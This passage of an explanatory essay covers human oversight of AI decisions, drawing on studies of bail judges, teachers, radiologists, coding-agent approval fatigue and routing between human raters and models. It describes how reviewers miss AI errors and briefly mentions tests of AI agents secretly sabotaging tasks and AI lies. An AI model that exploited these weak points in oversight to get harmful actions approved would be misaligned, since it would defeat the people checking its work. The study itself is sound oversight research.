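The study reproduces one such report. The tool scored the defendant 4 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for risk of missing court, and recommended release with regular visits to a supervising officer. The report also listed the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial officer recommended a harsher decision than the tool did, because there was a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, the defendant showed signs of mental illness, and he or she was already on release for similar charges.

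Some invented numbers show how one of these facts could rightly reverse the recommendation. Suppose that 15% of defendants with these scores commit misconduct if released, and that the judge detains a defendant only when the probability is above 40%. On the score alone she should release him. Now suppose that a documented threat to a witness is eight times as common among defendants who go on to commit misconduct as among those who don't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

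new odds = old odds × 8 = (15/85) × 8 = 120/85

which is a probability of about 59%. The judge should detain him. The tool made no mistake about the average defendant with these scores, but this defendant differs from the average in a way the tool had no means of registering.

A less informative fact would not change the decision. If an out-of-state address were 1.2 times as common among defendants who commit misconduct as among those who don't, it would raise the probability of misconduct from 15% to about 17%. With these numbers, a fact has to be nearly four times as common to justify an override. The score already takes into account whether a defendant is on pretrial release, so a judge who treats this defendant's existing release as an additional reason to detain him counts it twice.

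The weaker judges seem to have had trouble with this kind of sorting. Compared with the better group, they were less likely to release defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though these were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more likely to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

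In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, and the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. This is weak support for a training course, because when the researchers added the extra facts from the reports to their predictions, those facts explained only a small part of the gap between the groups, and the estimates were imprecise. Private information is the best available explanation for the useful overrides, but nobody has yet identified which information it was.

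The other two studies are less helpful here. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers' average results, so some exceptions may have been good, but the averages don't show which ones. Among the investors, naming a particular share did not measurably harm the more financially sophisticated, but it did harm the rest. Perhaps the more sophisticated investors had better reasons for their picks. But avoiding harm does not mean they improved on the AI, and sophistication did not protect investors who sent many messages or chose among finished portfolios.

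### When reviewers let errors stand

Judges and merchants did damage mainly by changing decisions they should have left alone. A reviewer can also fail by leaving a wrong decision in place, even when the right answer is in front of her.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, for which the fair mark was 2, so the proposed mark was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

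When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 when they thought the proposal came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

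The AI label made teachers' corrections somewhat weaker, but the larger problem was that they corrected too little under both labels. The proposed mark was three points off, and teachers who believed it came from a colleague still ended up nearly a point and a half away from the fair mark, or almost two points away when the proposal was too lenient.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers left the harsh AI marks alone because harshness made the AI seem competent. Their evidence is weak, since teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even in the harsh case. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, and no student's grade depended on it. On the other hand, errors should be harder to find in real marking, which seldom comes with a list of which answers are right.

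Several teachers objected that an AI has no information about a student's circumstances. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. This is a different kind of private information from the threat to a witness. It gives the teacher a reason to want a different outcome, but it doesn't show that the girl's answers deserved a higher mark. Whether marks should take such reasons into account is a value choice.

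Checking also takes time. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) describes a trial in British universities and colleges. The initial results suggest that AI marking with oversight by academics may not save time in the long run.

Programmers who use coding agents also review an algorithm's decisions, but at a faster pace. These AI systems write software and run commands on the user's computer, and many ask for permission first. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of its agent, Claude Code. In this mode, an automatic classifier decides which commands may run. One reason for the change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, is that users approved 97% of the agent's requests.

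Like a count of overrides, an approval rate doesn't measure how well people review. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also planted dangerous commands to measure how often testers caught them. According to the developer blog Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying attention to what they approve.

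The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these figures to justify a change to its own product, so an independent test would be welcome. It should also count the safe commands each reviewer blocks, because a classifier that blocked everything would have a 100% catch rate but be useless.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Hyrax's explanation is that developers read plans carefully and click through single commands by reflex. Users may also be better placed to judge plans, because a plan describes what the software will do, and the user knows what she wants it to do while the agent has to guess. She may have no such advantage with a single command, and she may well know less than the agent on a technical point. If so, the user is most useful at the planning stage, and her attention is largely wasted on reviewing a long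 series of single commands.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

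Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid it, a bank could pay somebody to click "approve". European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though somebody at the bank makes the final choice.

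Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

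These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's 2026 measure on firing, which addresses dismissals that an AI decides alone, follows a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. That bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to examine its output and gather other relevant information. This review requirement fits the evidence better than a ban on AI-only decisions alone. A manager who sees only the productivity score behind the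 system's recommendation to dismiss a worker has little basis for disagreeing with it. If she also has to gather other information, she may learn, for example, that the worker's scanner was broken for a week.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and compared what they require of reviewers with the research on what reviewers can do. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what is required. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, since an agency can answer any complaint about an algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it.

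Regulators reply that review fails under bad conditions, which can be improved. Under the European guidelines, reviewers should have authority and competence, and the AI Act adds training and support for the people an organisation puts in charge of oversight. Some of the evidence supports the regulators. A reviewer can do little if she lacks the power to change a decision or has to approve fifty requests an hour.

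But the bail judges already had much of what regulators ask for, including full authority to override, training in how the scores worked, and a report listing every fact behind them. Most still did worse than the tool. Public pressure did not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behavior after the vote.

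Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice publicly and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The break-even sum sets out what that evidence must show about accuracy, and the bail study shows one way to collect it. But that study needed more than three years of records, including the tool's recommendations, and dozens of judges who received their cases more or less by chance. An agency with two reviewers and a new system has none of this, and would probably have to start by planting known errors among the reviewers' cases.

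## Why can a human with extra information still make a decision worse?

The bail judges had the tool's score and a page of facts that the tool left out, yet most of them did worse than the tool. In decision theory, free information never hurts an ideal Bayesian on average, because she can ignore it. This imaginary reasoner updates every probability by Bayes' rule and then picks the option with the lowest expected loss. If she sees the AI's answer as well as her own evidence, she can match the AI's performance by always copying it, or decide as well as she would alone by disregarding it. She departs from these two policies only when doing so lowers her expected loss. A real person who does worse than the AI must therefore be making mistakes in how she combines its answer with what she knows.

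### What the AI's answer is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a model of that loss. It starts from the value of information. For any piece of information S,

v(S) = lowest expected loss without S − lowest expected loss with S

where "lowest" means that the person makes the best possible use of what she has. The value is never negative, since S can always go unused. Let H be what the person knows and A the AI's answer. Then v(H) is the value of her knowledge, v(A) is the value of the AI's answer to somebody who knows nothing else about the case, and v(A,H) is the value of having both. The answer's value to a person who already knows H is its marginal value:

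v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The value of the AI's judgment to someone who already has the human's, v(A|H), can be very different from its value alone, v(A). Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that one patient in a thousand has. The doctor and the AI use separate evidence, and each flags 70% of the patients who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, too low to justify a serious treatment, but two raise it to 83.1%. Each party's judgment is therefore worth almost nothing alone, but the AI's is worth a lot to a doctor who has her own. By contrast, v(A|H) is close to zero when an AI reads the same X-ray as an expert. The AI's reading may be excellent and would help a layperson, but it adds almost nothing to what the expert already knows.

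Real people don't make the best possible use of information, so the model subtracts a penalty:

benefit of assistance = v(A|H) − penalty

The benefit is the person's expected loss when she decides alone minus her expected loss when she decides with the AI. The penalty is the extra loss from using the AI's answer badly. Amin and colleagues prove the equation for squared error and related measures of loss, where the penalty is the average distance between her decision and the ideal one. For other measures, the equation holds by definition, because the penalty is defined as whatever loss she could have avoided. In both cases, the AI's answer makes her decisions worse exactly when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

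### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, a human makes decisions worse mainly through correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor is considering a risky operation for a condition that half of her patients have. A scan comes back positive, and positive scans are four times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. The result raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

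An AI reads the same scan and also reports 80%. The doctor treats this as a second opinion and multiplies the odds by four again, which raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, although the AI's report added no new evidence.

Suppose also that an unnecessary operation counts as a loss of 9 and an untreated patient as a loss of 1. By the threshold formula, the doctor should operate only if the probability that the patient needs the operation is above 90%. The correct probability is 80%, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from waiting and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from operating. The doctor and the AI would each have waited if deciding alone, but together they operate, which raises the expected loss from 0.8 to 1.8.

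Now suppose the AI had based its 80% on a blood test that is as informative as the scan and independent of it, given whether the patient has the condition. Then 94% is the correct probability, and operating is the right decision. The doctor sees the same two numbers and does the same calculation in both cases, so she can't tell whether the result is right unless she knows what evidence the AI used.

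This also explains how a less accurate AI can be more useful. If the blood test were weaker, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the AI would report 75%. But the combined odds would be 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92%, and the doctor would be right to operate. An AI that repeated her reading of the scan would be more accurate but would add no information.

Distrust can protect her from double-counting. If she gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4. She then gets 8 to 1, or 89%, in both cases and waits, which is right for the shared scan but wrong for the equally good blood test. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct her decision about the blood test but make her decision about the scan wrong.

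Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and his collaborators. About three quarters of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI tool they were using, yet on average, radiologists with the tool did only about as well as those without it. Their assessments moved in response to the tool's predictions, but they gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment and failed to allow for the fact that both often relied on the same information. When the tool was uncertain, radiologists did worse with it than without it.

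### Low, middle and high overlap

To find out when the penalty outweighs the benefit, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small, equally informative cues about some quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed. The person and the AI each get some of the cues and report the average of those cues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, so it ranges from 0, when all of the AI's cues are new to her, to 1, when none are.

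The model measures information by precision, which grows in proportion to the number of cues. Let τ_H be the precision of the person's information, τ_A that of the AI's, and τ_0 that of what everybody knows before looking at the case. The loss is the average squared error of the estimate. The person alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). A person who sees both but neglects the overlap has a loss of

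1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss she would have if the two sources really were independent. The second is the extra loss from their overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

The table below shows the results when τ_0 and τ_H are both 1. Its numbers are the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
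|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (low) | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% (middle) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% (high) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, most of the AI's information is new to the person, so even a weak AI helps. In the middle range, a weak AI mostly repeats what the person knows, and the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the few new cues. A stronger AI provides enough new cues to make up for it. With high overlap, the pair never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is, so the best arrangement switches from the person alone to the AI alone as soon as the AI becomes the better of the two. The border between middle and high overlap is 75% with these numbers, and it is higher when the person knows more relative to what everybody knows.

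The losses from double-counting are fairly small here because an estimate that is slightly too confident is only slightly wrong. When the AI is as good as the person and the overlap is 85%, each has a loss of 0.50 alone, and the person with the AI has a loss of 0.52. The harm was much greater in the operation example because the inflated probability crossed a threshold and led to the wrong action. Correlation neglect should therefore matter most where someone has to decide whether to act and many cases fall just short of the threshold.

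### Does the AI alone win in the end?

In every row of the table, the AI alone is eventually best. Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. An ideal Bayesian would never do worse than the AI alone, because she could always use her own cues or at least copy the AI. The claim is therefore about people's mistakes, and it depends on several assumptions.

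One assumption is that the AI can go on collecting cues while λ stays the same. Amin and colleagues defend this by supposing that a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, so that old and new ones arrive in steady proportions. But the AI can't share more cues with the person than she has. If λ is 45%, an AI with ten times her information would have to share four and a half times as many cues with her as she possesses. So λ has to fall at some point, and the loss formulas then give a less dramatic result. Rearranging them, the AI alone beats the person with the AI only if

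share of the person's cues that the AI also has > ½ × [1 + τ_H/(τ_0 + τ_A)]

The right-hand side is always more than one half, so however good the AI becomes, the person can make the decision worse only if the AI has more than half of her information.

For example, suppose a doctor has ten cues and the AI has a hundred, with τ_0 = τ_H = 1 as before. If four of the doctor's cues are among the AI's, the AI alone has a loss of 0.091 and the doctor with the AI has a loss of 0.089, so including her helps slightly. If eight are among the AI's, her loss with the AI rises to 0.094, which is worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues distinguish cues that an AI can get, such as test results, from those it can't, such as some physical observations. Where most of a doctor's knowledge comes from the bedside, their model doesn't predict that the AI will do better alone. That might change if hospitals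 installed cameras and sensors that gave the AI those observations too.

This result holds only for a person whose single fault is double-counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a second fault, in which the person multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor β. A β of 1 is the right weight, and anything lower is undertrust. If β is below one half, a strong enough AI does better alone than the person does with its help, even when the two share no evidence, because the person lets her own weaker evidence override the AI's.

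Kong and colleagues estimated β from an existing experiment, ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw an AI's response and gave a final answer. They used either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. Access to an AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but the estimate of β was 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of its proper weight. Under the researchers' model, if trust is at that level and the person's and AI's information doesn't overlap, the AI alone does better than the person using it once it has about 2.3 times the person's information.

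GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, and workers using it scored 85.1%. Llama alone scored 78.7%, and workers using it scored 79.5%, a difference that could be chance. When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker switched to the AI's answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. It chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only those two measures.

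Double-counting was not the main problem in this experiment. The estimated overlap, 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, was too small to measure how well the workers allowed for it, though the data ruled out the extreme case in which people ignore it completely. Overlap is probably greater when a radiologist and an AI read the same image. The experiment also used online workers and two models that are now old, and Kong and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to medicine or hiring.

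Another assumption is that people use their own information well when they have no AI prediction. The model leaves out a judge who puts too much weight on an out-of-state address whether or not she has seen a score. If she misreads her private information, giving her more of it may not help, and the case for automation is stronger than the model implies.

The remaining assumption is that people don't learn. Berger and colleagues found that explanations seemed to help only alongside feedback, which gives some hope that people can learn. Training has had mixed results. In an older study by researchers at MIT, only half of the people trained formed accurate ideas about when the AI was reliable. Even those who did were right only 63% of the time, partly because they didn't always follow their own rules.

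It may be easier to change the AI. Moehring told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that people find it hard to reason about several pieces of uncertain information, and suggested building AI tools with their users in mind. One way is to train the AI on information that its users lack, even if this makes it slightly less accurate on its own. Another is to give advice only where people need it. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes a simulated hiring experiment in which Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin tested this. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions. Those who received recommendations only when people were likely to be unsure or wrong made more accurate decisions than those who received ordinary predictions or no advice. A simulation is weak evidence about real hiring, but it supports the idea that the most accurate AI is not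 necessarily the best adviser.

### When nobody knows how the errors relate

An ideal Bayesian knows how often she is right, how often the AI is right, and how their errors are correlated. Few real reviewers know the correlation. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that without it, even a completely unbiased person has no safe way to combine two predictions.

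Peng and colleagues assume that both parties are calibrated, which means that of all the cases to which a party gives a probability of 90%, 90% turn out positive. A combining rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, for example by averaging them and rounding the result, or by following the more confident party. They call a rule "reliable" if it never does worse than the less accurate party in any situation. This is a low standard, much lower than complementarity. They prove that any reliable rule must follow the same party every time, except when the other party is absolutely certain.

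An invented example shows why. Two insurance companies each have an investigator and an AI that separately estimate the probability that a claim is genuine. Each estimate is either 90% or 20%. The table shows how many of 100 claims at each company are genuine and how many are fake.

| Investigator | AI | Company 1: genuine / fake | Company 2: genuine / fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 / 0 | 68 / 8 |
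| 90% | 20% | 0 / 8 | 4 / 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 0 / 8 | 4 / 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 / 8 | 0 / 16 |

All four parties are calibrated, and on its own, each would decide 88 of its 100 claims correctly. When the parties at Company 1 disagree, the claim is always fake, because one of them has noticed a flaw that the other missed. When the parties at Company 2 disagree, the claim is always genuine, because one of them has been too suspicious.

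Averaging 90% and 20% gives 55%, so a company that averages will pay every disputed claim. Company 2 will then decide 92 claims correctly, but Company 1 will decide only 80 correctly, fewer than either the investigator or the AI would alone. If the companies instead reject every disputed claim, Company 1 gets 96 right and Company 2 gets 84. An investigator can't tell from her own record or the AI's which kind of company she works for. She can find out only by checking who was right in past disagreements.

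Under the theorem, every rule that really combines the two parties' estimates does worse than both in some situation, but such situations may be rare in practice. Peng and colleagues point out two conditions under which combining predictions is known to work. One is independence, as when many jurors who are each right more often than not vote without influencing each other. Nobody can guarantee that for a person and an AI that learned from similar material. The other is having data on both parties' past predictions and the outcomes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, Felipe Yáñez and colleagues used such a method to combine human and machine judgments, taking each party's confidence into account. The combined judgments were better than either party's, even on tasks where the AI was already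 better than people.

The exception for certainty suggests a more modest job for a reviewer, who could follow the AI except when she is certain that it has made an obvious mistake. This is safe only if she is always right when she feels certain. Being right 95% of the time is not enough, because most of her errors may be in the cases where she and the AI disagree.

### Paying somebody to look

The person may also lack the motivation to check the AI's work carefully. Checking takes effort, and the better the AI is, the less often that effort turns up a mistake. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the more reliable the AI is, the more it costs to motivate people to oversee it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

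Suppose a reviewer spends $1 worth of time and effort checking a case, and checking always reveals an error if there is one. If her employer pays a bonus for each error she finds, checking is worthwhile for her only if the bonus times the probability of an error is at least $1. The bonus must therefore be at least $10 when the AI is 90% accurate and at least $100 when it is 99% accurate.

The employer pays $1,000 for 1,000 checks whether the AI is 90% or 99% accurate, but the checks find 100 errors at 90% accuracy and only 10 at 99%. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If each error costs the company $50, it should pay for checking at 90% accuracy but not at 99%, and a reviewer who stops checking at 99% saves time for everyone. If each error costs $500, checking is still worthwhile at 99%, because each $1 check prevents an average loss of $5. But a reviewer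 on a fixed salary bears the $1 cost of each check and receives none of the $5 benefit.

To pay a reviewer for each error corrected, the employer must know what the AI originally decided and whether the reviewer's change was right. Often the employer can see only whether the final result was correct, so it has to reward every correct result, including the many that the AI would have got right anyway. If the AI is 90% accurate and checking catches every error, checking raises the chance of a correct result by ten percentage points. The reward must then be $10 per correct result to make a $1 check worthwhile for the reviewer. Because every checked result is correct, the employer pays $10 for every case. At 99% accuracy, it pays $100 for every case.

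*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the pay needed to keep a reviewer working grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More sophisticated schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect record, may slow the growth, but the necessary pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Ordinary spot checks don't solve the problem either, because the AI was probably right on the cases the employer happens to check.

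Yin and colleagues' solution is for the employer to plant errors by replacing the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of cases, and to pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a $20 bonus makes a $1 check worthwhile, since the expected bonus per check is 0.05 × $20 = $1. This calculation doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so the scheme works as well at 99.9% accuracy as at 90%. The employer knows the right answers to the planted cases, so it can easily administer the bonus and correct any planted errors the reviewer misses. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or the reviewer will learn to spot them and let real errors through, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

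These models assume that reviewers work only for money, which is unfair to many doctors and judges. Still, some evidence suggests that people put in less effort when the AI is better. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the worse AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

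Bonuses also only increase effort. The example assumes that a $1 check finds every error, but a reviewer who can't recognise the AI's mistakes won't find them even for $100. Making errors easier to locate may be more effective. Suppose one AI is 99% accurate, and its ten errors could be anywhere in 1,000 cases. Finding them all takes 1,000 checks, or $100 per error. Another AI is 98% accurate, but all 20 of its errors fall within a known group of 100 difficult cases. Checking that group finds every error and costs $100, or $5 per error. Bastani and Cachon's research likewise supports AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, and Cachon considers knowing when to let the AI take a task a skill in its own right.

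## Can people catch the mistakes of an AI that is more accurate than they are?

A reviewer can improve the decisions of an AI that makes fewer mistakes than she does, provided she is right about some of the cases it gets wrong and somebody knows which cases those are. Two large experiments in 2026 measured these conditions separately. In both, people knew the right answer to many of the questions the AI got wrong, but hardly any of that knowledge improved the final decisions.

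### How many errors people could correct

The opportunity is the share of all cases in which a person working alone is right and the AI is wrong. Imagine a perfect router that always knew whose answer to use. It would be right whenever either of them was right, so its accuracy would be

AI's accuracy + opportunity

No way of choosing between the two answers can do better than that.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, with online workers on 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. Some questions asked for facts or tested the understanding of a long text, and others asked whether somebody was being deceptive, such as whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, at least three workers answered it, and the most common answer from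 each side counted. On the 952 questions that the researchers kept for the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the workers 49.9%.

The opportunity was 8.9%, so a perfect router would have scored about 78%. The real routers used the AI's answer when its confidence was high enough and the workers' answer otherwise, and some also considered the workers' confidence. The best of them scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952, more than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain may well be zero.

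An overlapping team then ran a larger study on tasks closer to overseeing AI, such as spotting an AI's lies and judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and the majority of three raters on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7%, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

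The researchers had kept only tests on which an AI scored below 70% in a first trial, because they wanted errors for people to correct. The 12.7% is therefore not an estimate for AI systems in general. If an AI is right 99% of the time, people have an opportunity to correct it in at most 1% of cases.

Still, the raters complemented an AI model better than a second model did, because the two models tended to fail on the same items, while people failed on different ones. When Shi and colleagues paired Sonnet with Gemini, a Google model, a perfect choice between the two would have been right on 74.9% of the test items. Pairing either model with the raters raised that limit to at least 78.1%.

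### Why routing by confidence gained so little

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and form of human help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the person and the AI together scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two working alone, though some combinations scored above it.

People also get some items wrong that the AI gets right. Out of 1,000 items, the raters' answers would have corrected 127 of Sonnet's errors but replaced 155 of its correct answers with wrong ones. A router that sends some cases to people improves accuracy only if they fix more answers than they make wrong in those cases.

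Suppose a signal picks out 300 of the 1,000 items, including half of the 127 that people would correct and 30% of the 155 that they would spoil. The signal is useful, because a random 300 would include only about 30% of the correctable errors. Yet the net gain is only about 64 − 47 = 17 items, or 1.7 percentage points out of a possible 12.7. In the study by Xu and colleagues, where the AI was much further ahead, people would have corrected 89 items in 1,000 and spoiled about 280. With the same signal, they would correct about 45 and spoil 84, so the organisation would do better to ignore its reviewers.

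The AI's confidence was a fairly weak signal of whether its answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Low confidence also tends to mark questions that are hard for everybody, and routing a question to people doesn't help if they can't answer it either.

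On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't help identify its mistakes. These were also the tasks on which people had the most to add. On one of them, the workers scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%. People noticed attempts to manipulate somebody, while the AI detected technical threats. A router based on the content of a case might use this difference better than one based on confidence. Shi and colleagues tested such a router and found that it identified more of the cases in which people were right, but also overrode more of the AI's correct answers.

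### What happened when the AI helped the raters

If people can't correct enough errors alone, an AI assistant might help them. Both studies tried two kinds of assistance.

In the simpler approach, the AI shows its most likely answers, each with a short reason, and the person chooses one. This is meant to help people notice when the AI's top answer is wrong. Shi and colleagues showed up to three answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence in each, so that raters wouldn't just pick the first answer or the one with the highest confidence.

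The other method is subtask delegation. The AI breaks a question into smaller ones, answers each and estimates how confident it is in each answer. It leaves the ones it is unsure about to the person, then combines all the answers. To check a claim about a company's oldest director, for example, the AI might list the directors itself and ask the person to find one missing date of birth. In the version Shi and colleagues used, the AI filled in its confident answers as suggestions that the rater could change, and the rater also reviewed the final answer.

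Assistance hardly changed the raters' overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when raters saw candidate answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

This loss did not show in the overall figure because raters also became more accurate on the items the AI got right. The table gives the results as correct answers per 1,000 items.

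| | Raters right where the AI is right | Raters right where the AI is wrong | Total right | Limit with perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no assistance | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 | 780 |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 | 724 |
| Gemini, no assistance | 492 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 624 | 766 |
| Gemini, subtasks | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 | 714 |

With subtasks, raters gave 73 more right answers where the AI was already right and 52 fewer where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by about two points, but accuracy alone is a misleading measure of oversight. An overseer adds nothing by agreeing with a correct AI, and the number of AI errors that the raters could have corrected fell by 40%.

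Raters seem to have accepted the AI's wrong answers even when they were also shown a correct one. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was correct, only 11% of raters who picked a candidate chose the correct one on a test of AI lies, and 16% on a test about emotional conversations. Both rates are worse than choosing at random. The raters could not see which answer the AI preferred, so its reasons for that answer were probably more persuasive.

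Subtask delegation often left people with little to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters were reviewing its answers rather than supplying missing ones. Xu and colleagues found that their version could also produce irrelevant subtasks. When the question was whether an AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the assistant produced subtasks about gardening and none about the suspicious behaviour. Accuracy on the deception tests did not improve. The method did better on questions that consist of separate parts, and raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts.

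Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so part of the difference may come from who rated which items under which condition rather than from the assistance. They also tested each method with only one model and can't say which method is worse. But Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On questions where their AI had low confidence, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

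### Whether experts do better

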